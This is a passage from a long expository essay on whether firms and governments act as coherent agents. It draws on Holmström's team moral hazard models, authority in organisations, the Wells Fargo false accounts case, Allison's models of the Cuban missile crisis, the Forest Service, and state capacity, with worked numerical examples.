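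The firm's assets must also be separate from its owners'. If a woman who owns a tenth of the bicycle firm goes bankrupt, her creditors can take her shares but not a tenth of the machines, and they can't close the firm unless most of the shareholders agree. A steel supplier can therefore judge the firm's credit without investigating its shareholders' personal finances. Hansmann and Kraakman call this affirmative asset partitioning. They think it matters much more than limited liability, which protects the owners' houses and savings from the firm's creditors. Owners could hardly arrange affirmative asset partitioning by contract, because each would need a waiver from every personal creditor, including future ones. The protection is weaker in a partnership that any partner may end, because a bankrupt partner's creditors can generally force the business to close.

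Ricks (2016), in *Organizational Law As Commitment Device*, calls this the dominant theory among scholars of business law, though he reconsiders what such law is for. Small businesses began to routinely use separate legal entities only fairly recently. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, in *Evolution of Organizations*, attribute the delay partly to the cost of the laws and enforcement these entities require.

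Owning the assets also gives a firm some power over people. Whoever controls the only bicycle plant in town can set the terms on which others work there. A wiki summary of Holmström's *The Firm As A Subeconomy* (1999) compares the firm to an island economy whose chief executive writes the rules. The inhabitants can leave, which limits how badly the chief executive can treat them.

### Which acts belong to the firm

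A firm can act only through people, so there has to be a way to tell the firm's acts from the private acts of its staff. The philosopher Peter French proposed one in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979). He argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of positions and levels of authority and a set of rules for recognising a decision as the corporation's own. These rules include the corporation's procedures and basic policies.

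If Ames, Bose and Cole agree over dinner that the capital is the best site, they are three people who share an opinion. On French's account, the firm has decided to build there if they vote for it at a properly called meeting, for reasons that fit the firm's policies, because the structure around their vote makes it a corporate act. French concluded that corporations have intentions and can bear moral responsibility, unlike a crowd, which has no such structure.

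Critics object that organisation charts seldom describe how firms decide, and *Seeing the elephant* similarly compares theories of corporate moral agency with how organisations behave. Suppose the purchasing manager has chosen the firm's suppliers for years and the board approves his lists without reading them. French can reply that the approval still makes each purchase the firm's act. That seems right for settling who must pay the supplier. But anyone who wants to predict the next purchase would need to study the manager, so the chart is a poor guide to the firm's goals.

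French's structure also gives members no reason to do the work. An engineer can know that the firm has decided to build a plant and that her drawings will count as the firm's, and still not make them.

### Ten partners who share equally

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) analyses this problem for groups in which people can see the total output but not who contributed what. Suppose ten partners share their firm's income equally. A partner who supplies effort *e* adds *e* to the income and bears a cost of *e*²/2, which is the money value of the tiredness and lost leisure. If every partner supplies 1, the income is 10, and each receives 1 and nets 0.5 after the cost of effort. No other common level of effort would leave them better off, because extra effort adds more than it costs only up to 1.

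But a partner who works a little harder keeps only a tenth of what she adds, so she stops at *e* = 0.1, where the marginal cost of effort is 0.1. If everyone does the same, the income is 1, and each partner receives 0.1 and nets 0.095 after subtracting 0.005 for effort. All ten would prefer that everyone supply 1, but then each could gain by supplying less. If nine partners supply 1 and the tenth supplies 0.1, the income is 9.1 and the tenth nets 0.91 − 0.005 = 0.905.

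Changing the shares doesn't help. Holmström proved that no rule for dividing the whole income among the partners can make efficient effort an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing her own effort alone. Border's (2004) notes, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, give a full proof. The example shows the idea. Suppose the income is 9.99 instead of 10 because one partner supplied only 0.99, saving herself about 0.00995 in effort, but nobody knows which partner it was. To deter all ten, the rule must cut each partner's pay by at least 0.00995, or about 0.0995 altogether. But the income has fallen by only 0.01, so these cuts would leave almost 0.09 undistributed, which the rule doesn't allow.

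Some evidence suggests that free riding costs firms money. *Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* used the payroll records of a copper mine that paid bonuses to teams of workers. It compared the mine's profits under the bonus system with the profits it could have made with full information. It attributed two-thirds of the shortfall to incentives and free riding within teams, and the remaining third to the contract being simpler than the ideal one. These shares come from fitting a model to the records, so their accuracy depends on the model's assumptions about what the miners wanted.

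### Monitoring

If somebody could see what each partner did, the firm could pay for effort directly. In the example, that would raise the partners' total net income from 0.95 to 5, so a monitor would be worth hiring for up to 4.05. The monitor may shirk too. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz suggested in 1972 giving the monitor whatever is left after everyone else has been paid, so that the monitor would have a reason to watch closely.

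Even a diligent monitor measures individual effort imperfectly. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström gives a formula for how strongly pay should depend on a noisy measure. If a worker receives a fixed wage plus a fraction α of measured output, the best fraction is

α = 1/(1 + *r*σ²*c*″)

Here *r* is the worker's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the noise, and *c*″ measures how fast the cost of extra effort rises. In the partners' case *c*″ is 1. With no noise, α is 1 and the worker supplies the efficient effort. α falls to 0.5 when *r*σ² is 1, and to 0.1 when *r*σ² is 9, where the worker tries no harder than the ten partners did. A stronger bonus would make her work more, but the firm would have to pay her too much for bearing the risk.

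The firm can judge effort more accurately by comparing workers who face the same conditions. If every salesperson sells little in a wet spring, the weather is probably the cause. But people whose pay depends on beating their colleagues have less reason to help them. They can also agree to work less hard.

### An outside owner

Holmström's solution was to stop dividing all of the income among the people who produce it. Suppose an outside owner promises each partner 0.6 if the income reaches 10 and nothing if it falls short. When the other nine each supply 1 unit of effort, a partner who does the same nets 0.1, and one who supplies less nets zero or less. Everyone therefore works, and the owner keeps the remaining 4. Holmström suggested that this gives firms whose owners and workers are partly different people an advantage over partnerships.

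But the contract has weaknesses. If each partner expects the others to do nothing, she will do nothing too, since reaching 10 alone would cost her 50. The owner also gains if the partners narrowly miss the target, because he then keeps 9.99 instead of 4. He could secretly pay one partner 1 to supply 0.99, and both would be better off. And if luck affects the income, the partners may work hard and still miss the target.

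Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that Holmström's impossibility result need not hold when the partners are risk-averse. He describes a "massacre" contract, which punishes all the partners but one, chosen at random, when the income is low. If the fines go to the partner who is spared, the money stays in the team, but in a team of ten, anyone thinking of shirking faces a nine-in-ten chance of a heavy loss. Few people seem likely to sign such a contract.

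Repeated dealings are a more ordinary remedy. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) lists them and the outside owner as two simple solutions. Suppose the ten partners work together every year and would all permanently go back to supplying 0.1 if the income ever fell short. A partner who shirks then nets 0.905 this year and 0.095 in each later year, against 0.5 every year if she keeps working. She does better to keep working if she values next year's income at least half as much as this year's. This depends on the partners staying together and being able to distinguish shirking from bad luck.

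None of these arrangements combines what the members know. The 2017 paper recounts a complaint about a professional cycling team whose managers told the riders to support a contender for the overall title, although he was unwell that day and the team's sprinter, Mark Cavendish, was strong. Even if every rider had pedalled as hard as possible, they would have been supporting the wrong teammate.

### Caring about the firm

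Members may also work because they identify with the firm and take its goals as their own. Suppose each of the ten partners values a pound for a colleague half as much as a pound for herself. One more unit of income then gives her 0.1 directly and another 0.45 through her colleagues, so she supplies 0.55 units of effort. Her pay minus the cost of her effort is about 0.40, four-fifths of what it would be with full effort, although she still cares more about herself than about anyone else.

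A firm can spend less on supervision when its members identify with it, because they will work for it even when nobody is watching. But this identification is hard to create deliberately, and members may identify with their department rather than the whole firm. A salesperson devoted to the sales department, for example, will work late to win it a larger budget, which may not help the firm.

### Supplying the premises of decisions

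A contract can't list everything a firm will need its staff to do. People who join a firm therefore usually accept authority, the right of somebody else in the firm to decide what they will do. In 1951 the economist Herbert Simon defined a worker as accepting a boss's authority if the worker lets the boss choose his actions within a certain range, which Simon called the worker's area of acceptance. A clerk, for example, might file any papers her manager hands her but refuse to forge one.

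Simon thought that direct orders were only one way to guide people, so in *Administrative Behavior* (1947, extract on AbeBooks) he chose the word "influencing" over "directing". He saw each decision as a conclusion from premises, some about facts and some about values. An organisation can supply the premises and leave the conclusion to the member. According to *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), he held that a scientific description of an organisation should list each person's decisions and the influences on them.

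Suppose the bicycle firm's head office gives its sales clerks a price list, a credit limit of 5,000 per shop and a rule that old customers come first. A clerk in the north then has to decide whether a particular shop is likely to pay. Head office doesn't know the shop and doesn't need to. If the clerk leaves, her successor will work from the same prices, credit limit and rule and probably make similar decisions, so the firm's behaviour can stay the same when its staff change.

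This method depends on the premises being true and on the clerk using them. A clerk can accept the credit limit and still judge a doubtful shop leniently because her cousin owns it. Her superior can catch this only by learning about the shop, which undoes much of the saving from leaving the decision to her.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) study superiors who know less than their subordinates. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors but often little control over it. The board may in turn defer to top executives, who may approve whatever projects the divisions send them.

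Suppose a manager and an engineer are looking for a new production line, and either may learn what the possible lines would yield. A line chosen blindly could ruin the firm, so if only the engineer learns this, the manager approves the line he recommends. He may recommend one that is good for the firm but not the best, for instance because he would find it more interesting to run. If the manager also knows what the lines would yield, she picks the one that is best for the firm. The engineer therefore has real authority only when he is informed and she is not.

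A boss's right to overrule her subordinate also weakens his incentive to look for information. Let *E* be the probability that she learns the facts, *e* the probability that he does, and *b* the value to him of getting his favourite option. Her favourite gives him only a fraction β of that value. If she has the last word, his information helps him only when she has none, so raising *e* is worth (1 − *E*)*b* to him. If he has the last word, raising *e* is worth more, (1 − β*E*)*b*, because even when she knows the facts, his information lets him choose his favourite instead of accepting hers.

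To put numbers on this, let the best line be worth 100 to the firm, let β be 0.5, and suppose the engineer's costs lead him to set *e* at 0.8 × (1 − *E*) in the first case and 0.8 × (1 − β*E*) in the second. The firm's expected gain then depends on how good his favourite line is for the firm:

| | His favourite is worth 90 | His favourite is worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| She decides but never learns the facts | 72 | 48 |
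| She decides and learns the facts half the time | 68 | 62 |
| He decides, and she learns the facts half the time | 74 | 56 |

In the middle row, she finds the best line half the time, for an expected gain of 50. When she fails, he is informed with probability 0.4, which adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 90 = 18 if his favourite is worth 90, for a total of 68. If she never looked, he would be informed with probability 0.8, and the firm would gain 0.8 × 90 = 72. So when their interests are close, a manager who is too busy to check does better than one who checks half the time, even if her time costs nothing. She would do best to give him the decision in that case, and to keep it and look into it herself when their interests are further apart.

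Aghion and Tirole conclude that giving a superior a heavy workload can benefit an organisation, because a superior with many subordinates can't interfere much with any of them. They limit this claim to work that calls for initiative. If everyone knows which acts are wrong, as with embezzlement, closer supervision makes people behave better. They also note that firms tend to leave purchasing and manufacturing to their divisions but centralise advertising and union negotiations, where a bad decision would affect other divisions. Since this evidence is mostly casual observation, they call for more thorough studies.

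A subordinate may also withhold information that would help his superior investigate. The engineer gets β*b* from the manager's choice if she becomes informed and can expect *eb* if she doesn't, so he helps her only if β is greater than *e*. If he is confident enough of finding a good line himself, he withholds his notes.

Holmström met this problem as a young planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. The company had built a large mathematical model to advise the top managers on investment, and he had to collect the data. People at the factories were suspicious and slow to provide it, and they wanted to know which numbers would get their plans funded. He gave up on the large model and built small ones to help individual factories plan. He also proposed that factories pay for their capital at a price set partly by an internal market. This failed, and he now thinks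 attempts to bring the market inside the firm are generally misguided. His experience is a reason for caution about Ngo's proposal to run a coalition's beliefs and plans through markets and auctions.

### Conflicts that firms leave unresolved

Authority can settle a dispute between departments, but somebody has to bring the dispute to the person in charge. Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that firms often act without taking this step. *Perspective—Administrative Behavior* presents their book as the culmination of work that Simon began. Cyert and March saw a firm as a coalition whose members have conflicting goals, and they described several ways it can act without anyone reconciling those goals.

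A firm with conflicting goals can attend to them in turn. Suppose a bicycle firm's customers want twenty models, while its factory wants long runs of two. The firm adds models after shops complain in the spring, then drops them in the autumn when its accountants complain about costs. A firm can also let each department decide for itself, treating its own problem as the whole problem. The sales office sets delivery dates and the factory sets its schedule, and departments leave each other alone as long as each meets some acceptable standard.

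Cyert and March called the resources a firm has beyond what it needs to keep its members contributing "organisational slack". Without slack, local decisions would soon conflict. If the bicycle firm keeps 200 finished bicycles in a warehouse, the sales office can promise quick delivery while the factory makes one model for a month. At 300 each, the stock ties up 60,000, but the two departments don't have to agree on a schedule. In a slump, the firm sells the stock to raise cash, and the departments discover that their plans are incompatible.

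Whether this counts as coherence depends partly on the period considered. A firm that attends to one goal in spring and another in autumn doesn't make long and short runs on the same machine on the same day, so its actions are consistent at each moment, but they may not be consistent over the year. If each change of models costs 10,000 and conditions are the same in autumn as they were in spring, the firm has paid 20,000 to return to where it started, like the board that traded sites with the land dealer. But if customers want variety in spring and don't care in autumn, the same sequence is a sensible plan. An observer can distinguish the two cases by checking whether the changes follow the market or the most recent complaint.

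Slack also avoids contradictions, by making it unnecessary to choose. A rich person who buys both houses instead of deciding between them isn't irrational, and neither is a firm that can afford a warehouse. But a firm's calm conduct in good years is weak evidence that it has a settled ranking of its goals. Its conduct in a bad year, when it has to give up one of them, is better evidence. Firms that use these methods seem to be coherent agents within a range of circumstances that depends on how much money they have.

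### Management in Indian textile plants

Slack can also hide plain waste. In a field experiment, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues offered free management consulting to large textile firms in India. They randomly chose which plants would get sustained help and gave the comparison plants only a diagnosis of their problems. In the plants that got sustained help, the consultants introduced routines such as recording defects, tracking inventory and maintaining machines. Productivity rose in these plants as quality improved and inventory fell.

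The researchers concluded that the owners had neglected these practices mainly because they lacked information about them. This usefully corrects models of shirking, which assume that everyone knows what to do and the only difficulty is getting them to do it. An owner who has no record of defects can't reward the workers who prevent them or tell which machine to repair. Since the consultants changed many practices together, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from better motives and how much from better information. It does show that a firm can sincerely pursue profit and still miss a good deal of it because it lacks routine records.

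### False accounts at Wells Fargo

Measurement can also draw people away from a firm's goals. A salesperson who has met her monthly target may delay further orders so that they count toward the next month's. Holmström's main example of this danger is the American bank Wells Fargo, which had a reputation for prudence and had avoided the scandals of the financial crisis. It made much of its money by selling additional products, such as credit lines, to its existing customers. It rewarded branch managers strongly for these sales and measured their performance daily.

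As the bank raised its targets, some managers began to open accounts for customers without telling them. The false accounts improved the figures and earned bonuses, but hardly anyone used them. Holmström, relying on Brian Tayan (2016), puts the bank's profit from them at $2.6 million and the cost to customers at about $2.50 per account. By his lecture in December 2016, the bank had paid $185 million in penalties, about 70 times that profit. Thousands of employees had been fired or had resigned, and the chief executive, John Stumpf, had left. Holmström thought the damage to the bank's reputation was by far the largest cost.

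His model of such cases has two activities that count equally towards a target, though only one is worth anything to the firm. Suppose real sales are worth 1 each to a bank and false ones nothing, and each kind costs the manager half the square of the amount he makes. If the bank pays the manager α for every sale it counts, he makes α of each kind. Together they gain α − α², the value of the real sales minus the cost of both kinds. This gain peaks at 0.25, when α = 0.5. If false sales were impossible, the best bonus would be 1. Here a bonus of 1 produces no gain, because the cost of the false sales cancels the net gain from the real ones.

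Each branch behaved like a coherent agent whose goal was a high number of accounts. Someone who assumed the branches had this goal could have predicted the false accounts, which would have surprised anyone who assumed that every branch was pursuing the bank's profit. Firing the managers who cheated does not change the goal, because senior managers set it. They chose the number of accounts as a stand-in for profit, and it was a good one while the targets were modest.

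Holmström recommends a smaller bonus for work the firm can measure when an employee also does work it can't measure well, such as building a reputation. With a smaller bonus, she gives up less pay when she spends time on the second kind of work. If the firm needs that work but can't measure it at all, the best bonus may be zero. Holmström thinks this helps explain why most firms pay most of their employees a fixed wage and guide them through rules and the design of their jobs.

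## How states and bureaucracies carry out a strategy

Governments depend even more than firms on rules and job design, because they have no profit to share and few officials produce anything a bonus could reward. Much of what officials do follows routines older than any current leader, so it is hard to tell whether a state has a strategy (a plan that connects its actions with its goals) or only seems to have had one in hindsight. Political scientists have often debated this question through the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy blockaded the island, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even.

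### Three models of the missile crisis

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *Essence of Decision* (1971) that people can use three models to explain what governments do, but mostly rely on one without noticing. He compared foreign policy to a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. A viewer would naturally assume that one player was trying to win, but the moves could also come from several organisations that each move their own pieces by habit, or from several players who bargain over every move.

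The usual model treats the state as a single chooser that has goals and options and predicts where each option would lead. It explains the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 quite well. Kennedy's advisers, known as the ExCom, considered doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike on the missiles, and a blockade. Doing nothing would have discredited American warnings, and an air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers and invited reprisals. A blockade showed resolve, left the next move to Khrushchev, and meant that any clash would happen at sea near the United States, where the American navy was strongest. But the model does not easily explain why the Soviet Union shipped the missiles in secret and then built the sites in a pattern that American analysts could recognise in aerial photographs.

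Allison's second model treats a government as a set of organisations that follow routines. Leaders can choose which routine to start, but they can rarely get a new one in a week. Allison took much of this from Cyert and March, who describe firms as attending to conflicting goals in turn. The model explains why Kennedy's advisers didn't get the small air strike they wanted, on the missiles alone. The Air Force started from an existing plan for a large attack on Cuba and proposed 500 flights against targets that included airfields, storage depots and artillery. Its manuals also listed the missiles as "mobile", so its commander wouldn't promise to hit them all. The following week a closer look showed that moving them would take six days, but Kennedy had already chosen the blockade. The routines don't explain why he rejected both doing nothing and relying on diplomacy, the options that existing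 organisations could have carried out most easily.

In the third model, officials with different jobs and interests bargain, and the result may be something none of them wanted. This model better explains why Kennedy refused to do nothing. Congressional elections were weeks away, and an invasion of Cuba by American-backed exiles had already collapsed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, humiliating him. Another failure would have cost him the confidence of Congress and of his own officials. But Allison also adopted the maxim that "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that officials' views follow from the posts they hold. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, did not fit it. His department would have carried out any attack, yet he first argued for a diplomatic response.

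### How much the president decides

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, points out other exceptions besides McNamara. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, had no department to defend, and President Kennedy's brother Robert and aide Theodore Sorensen were loyal to the president rather than to any office. A president also picks most of the other players, decides whose advice he hears and can dismiss them. Kennedy overruled the ExCom when it decided to bomb an anti-aircraft base that had shot down an American plane on 27 October.

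Krasner also disputes one of Allison's best examples of bureaucratic delay. Ten days passed between the decision to send a spy plane over western Cuba and the flight that found the missiles. Allison blamed a quarrel between the Central Intelligence Agency and the Air Force over who should fly it. By Krasner's count, the quarrel took up only five of the ten days; engine failure and bad weather took up the rest.

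He worries that blaming the bureaucracy excuses the people in charge. If bureaucratic routines produced the Vietnam War, voters had no reason to punish the presidents who fought it. He grants that officials set policy when a president isn't paying attention, but he says the president chooses not to pay attention. That view goes too far, because a president can follow only a few matters closely and depends on others for information even about those. Kennedy gave the crisis nearly all his time and still received a false report about how easily the missiles could be moved. In the terms Aghion and Tirole applied to firms, Kennedy had formal authority over the air strike, but the Air Force had some of the real authority.

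Krasner finds Allison more convincing on how the government carried out the decision. The Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface while Kennedy and his advisers didn't know it had made contact with Soviet vessels. Allison also suspected that the Navy had ignored an order to move the blockade closer to Cuba, but his evidence was indirect, since he inferred this from where the Navy first boarded a ship.

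### Simple rules and complicated behaviour

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, criticise the models' logic. They find that the routines and bargaining models overlap, since both can describe several actors with conflicting goals and limited powers of reasoning. It is therefore often unclear which model a piece of evidence supports.

They think Allison made the single chooser too simple, and that it therefore did worse than it should have. His version mostly has one goal, faces no uncertainty and ignores how an opponent will respond. To show what this leaves out, Bendor and Hammond describe a game in which the United States decides how closely to inspect Cuba and the Soviet Union decides whether to install missiles. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first:

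| | Installs missiles | Does not install |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects closely | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Inspects casually | −1, 1 | 2, 0 |

For every pair of choices, one side could have done better by changing its own. The only stable solution is for both to choose at random, with the United States inspecting closely with probability 1/3 and the Soviet Union installing missiles with probability 0.6. An observer who knew both sides' values exactly could predict these odds but not what either side would do, so a state can surprise people even if it is a perfectly coherent agent.

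Bendor and Hammond also reject Allison's inference that simple routines produce simple, predictable behaviour. Chess has only six kinds of piece, each with a few legal moves, yet nobody could ever play all the possible games. Even a one-line rule can produce erratic results. If each year's figure is 3.7 times last year's figure times one minus last year's figure, a start of 0.4 leads to 0.888, 0.368, 0.861 and 0.444.

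Organisations can also do better than their members. When the US Navy developed the Polaris missile, it had several teams work separately on the same essential component. If five teams each had an independent 30 per cent chance of finishing on time, the chance that at least one would do so was 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. An official who saw only the failures would have greatly underestimated the programme's competence.

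### What the archives corrected

Allison had little direct evidence about Soviet decisions, but historians now have much more. The Cold War International History Project (2024) has published notes from the Soviet leadership's meetings during the crisis, as well as Khrushchev's explanation of his motives to the Czechoslovak leader on 30 October 1962.

The crisis ended with a secret deal, which is the most important correction to the old story that American firmness made Khrushchev back down. The Wilson Quarterly's *Annals of Blinksmanship* recounts how that story began to change in 1969, when Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir revealed that he had privately made the Soviet ambassador an offer. The United States would promise not to invade Cuba and would withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, as long as it never had to acknowledge the exchange. A single-chooser account therefore has to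 explain a bargain as well as a retreat. Michael Dobbs also showed in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008) that the Soviet ships carrying weapons turned back on 23 October and were hundreds of miles away on 24 October, contrary to the famous scene in which they stopped at the blockade line as the two navies faced each other.

Russian files have also changed what we know about the failure to hide the missiles. The defence ministry declassified many of these files in May 2022, according to the Wilson Center, and *Blundering on the brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023) draws on them. Khrushchev expected palm trees to conceal the missiles. Soviet officers who surveyed the sites saw that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered only a sixteenth of the ground. They told their superiors, but the news never reached Khrushchev.

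According to HistoryNet, Anastas Mikoyan, a senior colleague, had already warned Khrushchev in person that the palms would not hide the launchers, and Khrushchev told him to drop the subject. Khrushchev chose to go ahead despite hearing the objection, which supports Krasner's emphasis on leaders, even though the episode looks like a typical organisational failure. The lost report may still have mattered, because the officers' measurements might have persuaded him where Mikoyan's opinion had not.

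Other discoveries support Allison's account of routines. On 27 October an American spy plane strayed over Siberia, and fighters took off in Alaska to protect it. Blanton's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be* notes that these fighters carried nuclear-tipped missiles as part of a standard deployment, and that the highest officials were mostly unaware of such dangers. Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* says that recent histories tend to see the crisis as a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe rather than an American victory. Allison revised his book with Philip Zelikow in 1999, but Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* finds that the new edition fails to explain the crisis and leaves some of the old conceptual problems unresolved.

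### Forest rangers who did as Washington wished

Some government agencies have been very successful at getting their staff to follow a common policy. In the 1950s the United States Forest Service had nearly 800 rangers, each in charge of a district of public forest, often far from any superior. Neighbouring ranchers and loggers wanted favours from them. *The Forest Ranger* (1960), by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, describes how the agency prevented the fragmentation he had expected under such conditions.

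He studied five districts in different parts of the country. He visited the rangers, interviewed them and their superiors, and read the agency's manuals and records. He looked first for influences that would make the rangers act differently from one another, such as local pressure and personal preference, and then for whatever counteracted those influences.

The agency began by making many of the ranger's decisions in advance. Suppose a rancher asked to graze 300 cattle. The ranger's manual specified who could hold a permit, and a plan for the land limited how many animals it could support. If the limit was 200, the ranger had little left to decide. He needed his superiors' approval before acting on large or unusual proposals. In terms of Simon's theory, which Kaufman borrowed from, the agency supplied the premises of the ranger's decision.

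The agency then checked what rangers did. Rangers filed frequent reports and kept diaries of their working time, and inspectors visited the districts. Forest users could appeal against a ranger's decisions, and his successor would see the condition of the land. A ranger who let his neighbour graze 300 cattle therefore risked being found out.

Finally, the agency chose and trained people who would want to follow its policies. Most of its rangers had studied forestry and already shared many of its ideas about managing land. The agency filled senior posts from within, so a young ranger who hoped for a career had reason to learn its ways. It also moved rangers every few years, before they grew too attached to one community, so their most lasting ties were often to colleagues in the service. Kaufman found that rangers generally did what the agency wanted and still felt independent, because they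 agreed with it.

Kaufman studied only five districts and had no similar agency without these methods to compare, so he couldn't show how much each method contributed. Rangers who already agreed with the agency when they joined might have behaved much the same without the diaries. He also saw a danger in the agency's success, since people so alike might fail to notice when its policies needed to change.

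The public's demands did change. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required the Forest Service to study the environmental effects of its major projects, and a 1976 law required forest plans that drew on several disciplines and on public comment. The agency hired more women and more biologists and other specialists. In *Herbert Kaufman's Forest Ranger Thirty Years Later* (1991), Terence Tipple and Douglas Wellman described a move from simplicity and homogeneity to complexity and diversity. In 1989 Jeff DeBonis, who planned timber sales for the agency in Oregon, founded an association of employees who objected to its environmental record. The agency still had manuals and inspections, but its staff no longer shared one profession's view of what forests were for.

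### Decisions in a garbage can

The rangers had clear goals and knew how to pursue them. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen described organisations whose members don't know exactly what they want, don't understand how their methods produce results, and come and go. The three researchers were thinking mainly of universities, but the description also fits some ministries.

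In such an organisation, a decision resembles a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they already have. For example, when a university committee meets to choose a dean, one professor raises the lack of parking, another has long wanted to merge two departments, and a third, who would have objected to the merger, is away that month. The committee may make the merger a condition of the new dean's appointment, although nobody planned it, because someone happened to have the idea ready when a decision was being made.

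Cohen, March and Olsen wrote a computer simulation of an organisation with ten participants, ten decisions and twenty problems. It ran for twenty periods, and decisions and problems arrived in a random order. In each period, every participant put energy into whichever available decision seemed nearest to completion, and the simulation assigned each unsolved problem to a decision by the same rule. The organisation made a decision when the energy spent on it was enough for all the problems attached to it.

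Suppose a decision has two problems attached, each of which needs 2.2 units of energy, and participants have supplied 3. The organisation can't make the decision yet because the problems need 4.4 units in total. If participants supply another 1.4, it makes the decision and solves both problems. But if both problems move to another decision first, no energy requirement remains, and the organisation makes the original decision without solving either problem. Cohen and colleagues called this "flight". They used "oversight" for a decision that the organisation makes quickly, before any problem is attached to it.

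They tried three workloads, three ways of distributing energy among participants, three rules for which participants could reach which decisions, and three rules for which problems could reach which decisions. With four orders of arrival, this made 324 runs. Flight and oversight were common, and decisions usually solved problems only when the workload was light or when problems couldn't move around freely. Important problems were more likely to get solved than unimportant ones, but important decisions were less likely to solve problems than unimportant ones.

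The simulation shows what would happen under these rules, not how often real organisations follow them. Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts also found, in *Recycling the Garbage Can* (2001), that it doesn't fit the verbal theory very well. If everyone can take part in every decision, all the simulated participants follow the same rule and move together from one decision to the next, which is much more orderly than the confusion the theory describes. Still, the simulation helps clarify a practical effect of the Forest Service manual. The manual determined what counted as relevant, so a ranger's parking problem could not become attached to a decision about grazing.

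### Taxing, counting and reaching people

A state with a settled strategy still needs the means to carry it out. In *The Autonomous Power of the State* (1984), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is what rulers can do without negotiating with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. A medieval king might have been able to execute a courtier on a whim, but he couldn't have found out what a villager 200 miles away had earned. A modern democracy has less despotic power but more infrastructural power, and it often has a record of people's wages soon after they are paid.

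Suppose a government sets an income tax of 10 per cent, but its officials know about only 40 per cent of national income and collect three-quarters of the tax due on it. The state receives 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.75, or 3 per cent of national income. A register that covered 80 per cent of income would double this without any change in the law. The same register would help the state find conscripts, vaccinate children or pay pensions, so infrastructural power is useful for many goals.

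Researchers often measure a state's capacity by the share of national income it collects in tax. But that share also depends on what the state chooses to do, since a government rich in oil may choose not to tax anyone. In 2017, Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang proposed a more direct measure, based on how accurately censuses record people's ages. People who don't know their exact age tend to give one ending in 0 or 5. If a census finds far more people aged 40 than 39 or 41, the state probably has poor records of its population. However, an accurate census doesn't show that the state can also collect taxes from a powerful landowner.

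### Whether competition removes incoherent states

Even if many states are incoherent, competition might leave mostly coherent ones. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states have no government above them to protect them, so they suffer if they don't look after themselves well. States also imitate successful rivals, much as firms in a market do. For example, after Prussia defeated France in 1870–71, other European powers copied its general staff and conscription system.

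In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted a state as dead when it lost control of its foreign policy to another state. About half the states on a map of 1816 no longer exist, and most of the deaths she recorded were violent. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die. Each rival has reason to seize the buffer state before the other does, however well that state governs itself. Violent deaths became very rare after 1945, which Fazal attributes largely to a norm against conquest that the United States supported.

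Selection would be slow even if coherence helped states survive. Suppose incoherent states have a 0.6 per cent chance of ceasing to exist each year and coherent ones a 0.3 per cent chance. If there were 100 of each at the start, about 74 incoherent and 86 coherent states would remain after fifty years, so the incoherent share would have fallen only from 50 to 46 per cent. Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, but the state survived and has kept its seat at the United Nations.

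These findings count against selection by death, but they are weaker evidence against Waltz's theory, because he wrote that states die much less often than firms. Imitation and the fear of losing a war can change states much faster than selection by death can. But governments can copy another state's weapons and offices without getting their own departments to work together, so imitation may spread the outward form of a strategy more easily than its coherence.

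### Whether strategy is an illusion

In *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000), Richard Betts of Columbia University examined ten objections to the idea that governments can use force according to a plan and get what they intended. In some, the problem is that war is too unpredictable for leaders to calculate the results, and people later credit the lucky ones with foresight. In others, the problem is execution, because armed forces have goals and habits of their own and democracies settle on compromises that may work worse than either side's plan.

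Luck makes it hard to judge a state's strategy by its success. If 64 governments each fought six wars whose results depended on a coin toss, we should expect one of them to win all six, and historians would probably admire its strategy. Winston Churchill's decision to fight on in 1940 succeeded despite poor reasoning. The historian David Reynolds called it the right policy for the wrong reasons, because British leaders greatly overestimated the weakness of the German economy.

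Complicated plans are also fragile. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of working and the plan needs all of them, its chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With three steps it is 73 per cent. Betts thought that strategy could work but was difficult and often failed, and he favoured simple plans and caution about using force.

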